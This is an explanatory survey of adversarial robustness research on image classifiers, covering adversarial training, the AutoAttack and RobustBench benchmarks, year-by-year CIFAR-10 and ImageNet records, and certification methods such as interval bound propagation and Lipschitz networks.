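# The perceived plateau in adversarial robustness and the move of researchers to other problems

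## What is robust accuracy and how is it measured?

Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build image classifiers that still give the right answer when an attacker slightly changes the pixels. After about 2019, benchmark scores rose more slowly and improving them took more resources, and some leading researchers spoke of a plateau. How real was that plateau, and did it cause researchers to move to other problems?

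One of the problems researchers moved to was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Comparing it with adversarial robustness is useful because people moved from machine learning into AI safety through both fields.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on the attacker

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to such changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes one conventionally trained model for reference. That model labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none after an attacker has altered them.

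A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever an attacker does within a set of rules, called the threat model. The threat model defines what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, which is called the "white-box" setting.

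Most of the work uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger. A yearly contest based on it began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The contest version has 1,000 categories, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, at full photographic resolution (*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, 2012).

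A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The most common threat model limits how much an attacker can change each number. A change limited in this way is called an ℓ∞ perturbation, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker can set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and can change the other 3,071 values by up to eight steps at the same time. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255, so the attacker could set the same red value only between 116 and 124.

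An ℓ2 limit instead caps the perturbation's total Euclidean size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of that to move a single value by about 127 steps, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two. Scores under the two limits measure resistance to different attackers, so they are not directly comparable.

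*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took these limits from earlier literature, which had chosen them so that an image's true label should stay the same. This assumption mostly holds, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human study that it fails for roughly one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images. *RobustBench* also acknowledges that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense.

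### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work builds on, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255. L is the loss, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label, and E is the average over images and labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The defender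 then solves the outer minimization by choosing the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) )

x(t) is the altered image after t steps. The gradient ∇L tells, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus, and α is the step size, so every value moves by α in whichever direction does more damage. Π is the projection: it pushes any value that has left the allowed range back to the edge. With a step of 2 and a limit of 8, a red value that starts at 120 and keeps getting a positive gradient goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection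 returns it to 128. In practice the search starts from a random point inside the allowed range. Each training step then updates θ on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones.

This was not guaranteed to work, because the loss has many separate peaks and each run of PGD finds only one. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around single images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, so a single run reached a loss close to the highest that any run would find. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

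Their CIFAR-10 model reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Under attack, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench now lists a model from the same paper at 44.04% under a much more thorough test. The conjecture has therefore held up rather well for this kind of model, but the single-step figure would have overstated its robustness by twelve percentage points.

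### AutoAttack

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks tried, so a weak or badly tuned attack inflates it. This was the field's main measurement problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed much of it to two features of ordinary PGD.

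PGD can overestimate robust accuracy for two reasons. The first is its fixed step size, because the result depends strongly on the value chosen. The second is its usual loss function. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. When they divided the model's raw output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

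Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the allowed limit, checks at intervals whether the loss is still climbing, and if not halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss: the lead of the correct class over a rival class, divided by a gap between the model's highest scores and those further down. Because it is a ratio, multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
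- FAB, the third, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It queries the model up to 5,000 times per image and works from the outputs, so it can catch models whose gradients mislead the other three.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to change to a wrong classification, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The documentation for RobustBench, software by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small example with 50 test images. The model classified 46 of the clean images correctly. Under a simple PGD attack, it still classified 29 correctly, or 58%. The first AutoAttack component reduced that number to 27, and the second reduced it to 26, or 52%, with two components left to run.

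Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Because the same test produced all the new figures, the defences could be compared fairly, perhaps for the first time. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

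### RobustBench and its two columns

RobustBench has ranked robust classifiers since 2020, mainly by AutoAttack. Its maintainers bar three kinds of model because a fixed set of attacks cannot test them reliably. The first has gradients that are generally zero, for instance because it rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels. The second involves chance, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. The third solves an optimisation problem every time it classifies an image, which makes gradients very hard to compute. Such designs often obstruct the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The rule does narrow the benchmark, since a defence of a barred kind would be left out even if it worked really well.

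A new entry also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model so that the maintainers can evaluate it themselves. Developers may train on additional data, including synthetic data (images produced by a generative model), but the leaderboard marks entries that do.

Each entry has two robustness figures. The "AutoAttack" column gives the result of the standard test. "Best known" gives the lowest accuracy obtained by AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. The other evaluation is often an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence being tested. For most entries the two figures agree to within a tenth of a point, but the gap can be several points. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack figure on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, 75.28%, but an attack that accounted for its added component lowered this to 73.10%, and it ranks second. Stable Neural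 ODE fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker added adversarial examples made against the model it was built on.

The leaderboard ranks by the "best known" column, which is the right one for measuring progress. A rise in the AutoAttack column alone may only mean that a defence has got better at resisting AutoAttack. The software automatically warns of this in one case, when Square Attack fools more images than the gradient attacks did, with a threshold of 0.2 percentage points. Because Square Attack has less information, this result means something is probably wrong with the gradients, and the maintainers flag the entry as potentially unreliable.

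### An upper estimate and a lower bound

Barring evaluation errors, empirical robust accuracy, even the "best known" figure, is an upper bound on true robustness. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust by producing an altered version that the model misclassifies, but when an attack fails, a different one may still succeed.

Certification instead tries to prove that no allowed change to an image can alter the model's answer. A verifier considers every allowed version of the image together and computes how small the correct class's lead over its rivals could become. If the lead stays above zero, the guarantee holds against any attack, including those invented later. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a guarantee (some methods give it with very high probability instead of certainty). Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out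 in *SoK* that exact verification is an NP-complete problem, which makes it impractical for large networks. Verifiers therefore usually compute a cautious underestimate of the lead. If a verifier fails to certify an image, either the image is not robust or the underestimate was too loose, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

In a made-up example, a model correctly classifies 93 of 100 clean test images. AutoAttack finds changes that make the model misclassify 19 of these, which leaves 74, and a verifier certifies 35 of the 74. Clean accuracy is then 93%, empirical robust accuracy 74% and certified robust accuracy 35%. The seven images that the model misclassified when clean also count against its robust accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged.

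That leaves 39 images that the attacks could not break and the verifier could not certify. For each, either an adversarial example exists that nobody has found, or none exists and the verifier was too loose to prove it. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anything from 35% to 74%. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, and a tighter verifier might raise the lower one, without any change to the model.

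For a model that has been seriously tested, the true robust accuracy is probably closer to the top of such a range than the bottom. Croce and colleagues judge that the upper bound, which comes from attacks, is usually much tighter than the lower bound, so RobustBench does not measure the lower one. Li and colleagues report that exact verification can certify high robustness in models with strong empirical defences when the networks are small enough, while most verifiers that use less computation cannot. Much of the gap in those cases therefore came from the verifier. These findings do not show whether the model is robust on any particular image among the 39.

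Real scores like 74% and 35% come from different models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that adversarial training produces networks that resist attack well but are hard to verify, whereas training for certification produces networks that are easier to verify, often with lower clean accuracy. RobustBench lists all three figures for one CIFAR-10 model trained for certification. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64% and its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%. The gap between the last two leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

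## How far has measured robustness risen on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet since 2019?

On RobustBench, the highest "best known" robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 73.71% in 2024. Nearly all of that rise came in 2020, 2023 and 2024. On ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the highest figure rose from 29.22% in 2019 to 59.68% in 2023. A model not on the leaderboard reached 71.0% in 2024.

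### The CIFAR-10 record year by year

Since Mądry and colleagues, five papers have held the record at the end of a year. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) added unlabelled images to the training data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combined extra images with a much larger network. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) improved slightly on that result. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the network's design and trained it on synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used more synthetic images and an even larger network.

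Robust error in the table is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Record holder | Gain in points | Robust error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | Mądry and colleagues | – | 55.96% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Carmon and colleagues | 15.49 | 40.47% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Gowal and colleagues | 6.34 | 34.13% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.69 | 33.44% | 92.23% |
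| 2022 | 66.56% | unchanged | 0 | 33.44% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Peng and colleagues | 4.51 | 28.93% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2.64 | 26.29% | 93.68% |
| 2025 | 73.71% | unchanged | 0 | 26.29% | 93.68% |
| 2026, to April | 73.71% | unchanged | 0 | 26.29% | 93.68% |

The jump in 2019 looks larger than it was, because the leaderboard has only one model from 2018. From 2019 to 2024, record robust accuracy rose by 14.18 percentage points, an average of 2.84 a year, and robust error fell by 35%.

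For more than two years, the record rose much more slowly than that average. Gowal and colleagues set their record in October 2020, and over the next 28 months it rose by 0.69 points, or 69 of the 10,000 test images. Anyone looking at the leaderboard in late 2022 had good reason to call this a plateau. It ended in February 2023, when Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Over 2023 and 2024 together, the record rose by 3.58 points a year, faster than the five-year average. Measured by the proportional fall in robust error, 2023 was nearly as good a year as 2020. The error fell by 16% in 2020, 2% in 2021, 13% in 2023 and 9% in 2024.

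The leaderboard has not changed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with conventional ones, found that the leaderboard's newest model still dated from 2024. However, developers may have stopped submitting models to it, and higher scores do exist elsewhere.

Scores under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 followed a similar pattern. The best figure in the lists that Croce and colleagues publish with their software rose from 69.24% in 2019 to 80.53% in October 2020, 82.32% in March 2021 and 84.97% in February 2023, and has not risen since.

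These figures all come from the same later test, AutoAttack, so they differ from those first reported. The early papers overstated some of the progress. For example, the leaderboard lists *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) with a robust accuracy of 58% as originally reported and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

### Where the CIFAR-10 gains came from

Most of the record models are WideResNets, networks named for their depth and width. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic version. It has 267 million parameters, compared with 36 million for WideResNet-28-10 (Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, AAAI 2025). Because many leaderboard entries share a network or a training set, comparing them shows roughly how much of the gains came from the network and how much from the training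 data.

Better training explains much of the early progress. On WideResNet-34-10, with no images beyond CIFAR-10's own, the method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, reached 53.08% on the same network with a different loss, known as TRADES:

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

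Here f(x) is the probabilities the model gives to the classes, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The L term pushes the model to label unaltered images correctly. The D term penalises it when an allowed change to the image shifts its probabilities, even if the predicted label stays the same. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on one of their models, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%.

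Later methods raised the score on WideResNet-34-10 to 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, still without additional images. A 2024 entry with the same network is lower, at 57.30%. Across networks of all sizes, the best result without extra or synthetic images was 53.08% in 2019, 57.14% in October 2020, 58.04% in 2022 and 58.09% in 2024. The 2019 model had a very slightly easier limit, 7.9/255. The word "plateau" best fits these results, which have risen by less than one point since October 2020.

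Additional images had a much larger effect. Five leaderboard entries use WideResNet-70-16 with different training data:

| Images added to CIFAR-10's own | Date | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2020 | 57.14% |
| Extra real images | October 2020 | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | March 2021 | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | February 2023 | 70.69% |

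The two models from October 2020 come from the same paper, so the 8.73-point difference between them is a fairly direct measure of how much the extra real images helped. The effect of the one million synthetic images is harder to isolate, because Rebuffi and colleagues also changed how they cropped and mixed the training images. The 2021 and 2023 models are easier to compare, because Wu and colleagues list the same network, batch size and number of passes through the data for both. The 2023 model scored 4.59 points higher with half as many synthetic images, so the quality of the images evidently mattered more than their number. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 showed the same pattern, reaching 63.38% with 100 million images in 2021 and 67.31% with 20 million better ones in 2023.

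In 2021, the best score without extra real images rose from 57.14% to 66.10%. Synthetic images had caught up with real ones, but the overall record barely moved because extra real images had already raised it in 2020.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic images more directly by training one network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its robust accuracy against 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with CIFAR-10's own images alone, 73.77% with nine synthetic images for every real one, and 73.56% with synthetic images only. AutoAttack would have given lower figures. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. Such networks need a lot of data, so a WideResNet would probably have gained less.

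Larger networks help mainly when there are enough images to train them on. With 100 million synthetic images, a small ResNet-18-type network reached 58.50%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Without additional images, Gowal and colleagues got 56.82% from WideResNet-34-20 and only 57.14% from the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Changes to network design have added less. Peng and colleagues' adjusted network scored 0.38 points higher than an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images.

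The latest leaderboard record resulted from several changes made together. Wu and colleagues note that, compared with earlier work, Bartoldson and colleagues used more synthetic images (300 million instead of 50 million), a better generator, a somewhat larger network, and more passes through the data (10,000 instead of 2,000). A smaller network from the same project scored 71.59%, so network size may account for about two points of the final 73.71%.

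Robust accuracy without extra real images rose 20.63 points, from 53.08% in 2019 to 73.71% in 2024. About two thirds of that gain, 13.55 points, came on one network, WideResNet-70-16, as researchers first added synthetic images and then improved them. Changes in training also contributed to those 13.55 points, but data was the main source of progress after 2020.

### Why MeanSparse does not hold the record

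The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model, described in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), has an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, which some papers give as the record.

MeanSparse takes a model that has already gone through adversarial training and adds a small operation to its internal values. Each internal feature has an average μ over the training data. If a feature's value a lies within a threshold T of that average, the operation replaces it with the average, and otherwise leaves it alone:

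g(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and g(a) = a otherwise

The idea is that small variations around the average do little for accuracy but give an attacker something to exploit. However, the operation also interferes with attacks that follow gradients. Suppose μ is 1.0 and T is 0.2. Feature values of 1.15 and 1.16 both become 1.0, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't direct the attack to raise the value, even though raising it to 1.21 would cross the threshold and change the output.

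The attack that lowered the score to 73.10% gets around this with a standard technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged to get its output, but replaces the flat operation with a smooth one when computing gradients, so that the search can get past the threshold. AutoAttack's two gradient searches were enough with this one modification. RobustBench's automatic warning had not flagged the model, so finding the problem required an attack fitted to the model.

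The same thing happened on other benchmarks. The table compares models with and without MeanSparse. The AutoAttack scores for the ℓ2 and ImageNet models come from Bunzel, and those for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, come from RobustBench.

| Benchmark | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
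| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, Peng and colleagues' model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score by between one and three points in all five cases, but the best known estimate of robust accuracy is now lower in each case than that of the original model. These estimates are all upper estimates, so they do not prove that MeanSparse makes a model less robust, but they mean that the higher AutoAttack scores are no longer evidence that it makes one more robust.

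Quoting 75.28% therefore overstates the record by 1.57 points and makes the 2024 gain look like 4.21 points when it was 2.64. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so names MeanSparse as the most robust model on all four leaderboards he examines. On ImageNet, this method shows a rise to 62.12% in 2024 that does not appear in the best known figures. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for robustness testing, makes the opposite mistake and still treats the 70.69% model from 2023 as the state of the art.

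### ImageNet

Robust models for ImageNet started lower and improved faster. The 2019 figure is for a model that Engstrom and colleagues released with their *Robustness* library. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) used a wider network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) was the first to set a record with a vision transformer. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues) reached 59.56% in February 2023, and *MIMIR* (Xu and colleagues) reached 59.68% that December.

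| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Record holder | Gain in points | Robust error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29.22% | Engstrom and colleagues | – | 70.78% | 62.56% |
| 2020 | 38.14% | Salman and colleagues | 8.92 | 61.86% | 68.46% |
| 2021 | 38.14% | unchanged | 0 | 61.86% | 68.46% |
| 2022 | 47.60% | Debenedetti and colleagues | 9.46 | 52.40% | 73.76% |
| 2023 | 59.68% | Xu and colleagues | 12.08 | 40.32% | 78.62% |
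| 2024 to May 2026 | 59.68% | unchanged | 0 | 40.32% | 78.62% |

From 2019 to 2023 the ImageNet record rose by an average of 7.6 points a year, more than twice the CIFAR-10 rate, and the yearly gains grew. No new record was set for about two years before September 2022, but the record then rose faster than before, which is hard to reconcile with a general plateau. The pause on the leaderboard only begins in February 2023. The evaluation uses 5,000 images, so *MIMIR*'s 0.12-point lead over Liu and colleagues amounts to six images.

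The gains also had different causes from those on CIFAR-10. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using no additional training data, so almost all of the rise to 59.68% came from network design, network size and training methods. Changes in training raised the score of Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, from 38.30% in a 2022 model to 56.16% in one that Liu and colleagues trained a few months later. Their larger Swin-L scored 3.4 points higher still.

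Network design mattered too. The best ResNet-50 on the list, from 2020, scores 34.96%. A slightly modified ConvNeXt-T, a newer design of about the same size, reached 49.46% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), and the paper's larger versions scored 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%. The older WideResNet-50-2 has gained only about two and a half points since 2020, from 38.14% to 40.60%, so researchers who stayed with older networks would have seen much slower progress than the record suggests.

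### Results missing from the leaderboard

The largest result missing from the leaderboard is also on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added more than a billion web images to the training data, as others had added data for CIFAR-10. Their best model reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, 11.3 points above the leaderboard's record, and cut robust error by a further 28%. They ran the full AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images, following RobustBench's procedure. They report no adaptive attack, but the model is a standard vision transformer without an added component like MeanSparse, so there is less reason to expect a large drop under one.

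Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues trained the image network to match its output to a fixed language model's encoding of the caption, even under attack. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with two attack steps, then trained briefly at full resolution with three. The final model still took about twelve times as much computation as the previous record holder.

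Their intermediate results separate the causes. These are scores against 20 steps of PGD, so they run a little higher than AutoAttack's:

- A medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-B, trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million images, scored 52.5%. The larger ViT-L scored 54.7%, and the still larger ViT-H only 54.9%.
- When Wang and colleagues gave ViT-L a set of about 13 million images, without training it for longer, the score rose to 56.1%. Longer training on those images took it to 58.3%.
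- On that larger set ViT-H was clearly better than ViT-L, at 60.5%.
- With 400 million web images ViT-L reached 62.2%, and ViT-H reached 68.2% with more than a billion.

As on CIFAR-10, a larger network helped little without more training images. The billion-parameter model behind the 71.0% result scored only 1.2 points higher than ViT-H under AutoAttack when both were trained on the same data.

The best CIFAR-10 result outside the leaderboard is from Wu and colleagues. Their largest vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of their tables), 1.26 points above Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained it with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 and the 50 million synthetic images from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They too tested only with AutoAttack, and their network is also a standard design.

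Here the additional gain came mostly from longer training. The model scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% after 10,000. A network less than a third of the size scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes, against 70.69% for WideResNet-70-16 with the same images and number of passes, so the design helped a little and size slightly more. Wu and colleagues also raised the best ℓ2 result to 86.06% and the best CIFAR-100 result to 44.07%. If their model counts, the CIFAR-10 record still rose slowly in 2025, by about a point.

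Other recent papers report robustness well below the record, often because they have a different aim. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) concerns fast adversarial training, which uses an attack that needs much less computation. Models trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness partway through training, as happened about half the time with the paper's basic method. With a safeguard, the model stayed robust in all four runs and averaged 50.45% under the full AutoAttack on a ResNet-18. Two fast-trained models of similar size from 2020 score 43.21% and 43.93% on RobustBench. Fast training has thus improved by more than six points, but a ranking of the best models doesn't show this.

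*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an addition to existing models on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, using several PGD-type attacks and AutoAttack. Another 2026 method in its comparison scores 48.10% under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10, five points below what TRADES achieved on the same network in 2019. Papers of this kind compare additions to a common, rather basic training method, so their scores are weak evidence of how much the best models have improved.

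### Did clean accuracy pay for the gains?

On both benchmarks, accuracy on ordinary images rose along with robustness, although a model can gain robustness by giving up some of that accuracy. This clean accuracy increased with each new year-end robustness record up to 2022, and it was higher still for the 2023 and 2024 record holders.

Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than conventional ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with conventionally trained models on the same datasets. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the robust models' clean accuracy averages 12.01 points below that of the best conventional model, which reaches 99.50%. On ImageNet, the average gap is 17.88 points, and the best conventional model reaches 91.00%. These numbers come from Bunzel's tables; his figure captions contain numbers that contradict the tables.

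Much of that gap arises because the best conventional models often use different network designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared robust models with conventional versions of the same or a similar network, the average gap shrank to 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is less certain because he found no published conventional score for many networks and had to use the score of a related design. For the ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores, the gap to the best conventional model is 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

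The gap in clean accuracy between robust and conventional models has narrowed. The average robust CIFAR-10 model was 12.4 points behind the best conventional model in 2019 and 8.1 points behind in 2024. On ImageNet the gap fell from 25.0 points to 13.7, although the 2019 figure comes from a single robust model. Among the newest results outside the leaderboard, Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, about a point above the conventional WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench uses for reference. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model has 83.9%, well above the 76.52% of the conventional ResNet-50 on the same list.

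## How far has provable robustness risen?

Certified robust accuracy has stalled under one limit and kept rising under others. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the record rose from 32.04% in 2018 to 40.39% in 2022 and had not moved by June 2026. With a smaller limit of 2/255, it rose from about 54% in 2019 to 65.08% in 2026. Under small ℓ2 limits, it has risen almost every year. The pattern depends partly on which of three main methods researchers use to certify a network.

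### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the range of every later value in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that this simple method could outperform more elaborate ones. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds offsets b. A range with centre μ and half-width r then becomes a range with

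μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Most networks follow such a layer with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. IBP applies it to both ends of the range.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate this with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y is never negative. The bound is exact here because y reaches 0 when both inputs are 1.

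IBP can also be very loose. Suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1, and the correct class's lead is ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1). The first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so IBP's lower bound on the lead is 1 − 2 = −1, and it cannot certify the input. But the lead is always (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1. IBP combines the first term's minimum, at x = −1, with the second term's maximum, at x = 1. In a deep network such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

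Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to suit IBP. Their loss uses the worst scores that IBP's bounds allow, which are the lowest for the correct class and the highest for every other class. They combined this with the ordinary loss and gradually raised the attacker's limit from zero. On the resulting CIFAR-10 network, IBP certified 31.56% of test images at 8/255. A much slower solver, given ten minutes per image, raised that only to 32.04%, so training had removed nearly all of the looseness in IBP's bounds.

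*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined IBP with a tighter bound called CROWN, which expresses the lead in terms of the original input. If a ReLU's input might be positive or negative, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the input is always positive, CROWN needs no approximation. In the example above, x cancels out and CROWN gives the exact lead of 1. The combined method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the inner layers, where CROWN is slow, and CROWN for the final scores. At 8/255, the weight on CROWN falls to zero during training, so the last stage uses IBP alone.

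Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, so dropping the tighter bound can help. Earlier researchers attributed the worse results to a loss that changes less smoothly as training adjusts the parameters.

### Lipschitz networks

A second approach limits how fast a network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. When a two-class classifier decides by the sign of a single score, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L. With a score of 0.8 and L = 2, no input change smaller than 0.4 can change the classifier's answer.

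With more classes, the relevant quantity is the margin, the lead of the highest score over the second highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a general formula, which for the two usual norms becomes:

- ℓ2 radius = margin / (√2 · L)
- ℓ∞ radius = margin / (2 · L)

The 2 appears because the top score can fall by L·d while another class's score rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.57 under ℓ2 and 0.4 under ℓ∞. The calculation takes only one run of the network, so it requires much less computation than a separate verifier.

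Keeping L small is difficult. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on L, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024. A margin of 0.8 would then certify an ℓ2 radius of only 0.0006. Developers therefore give every layer a constant of 1. For ℓ2 they mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

This approach works poorly for ℓ∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some simple tasks with d on/off inputs, such as detecting whether any input is on, a standard network with constrained layers cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d). Other designs can achieve a radius of 1/2.

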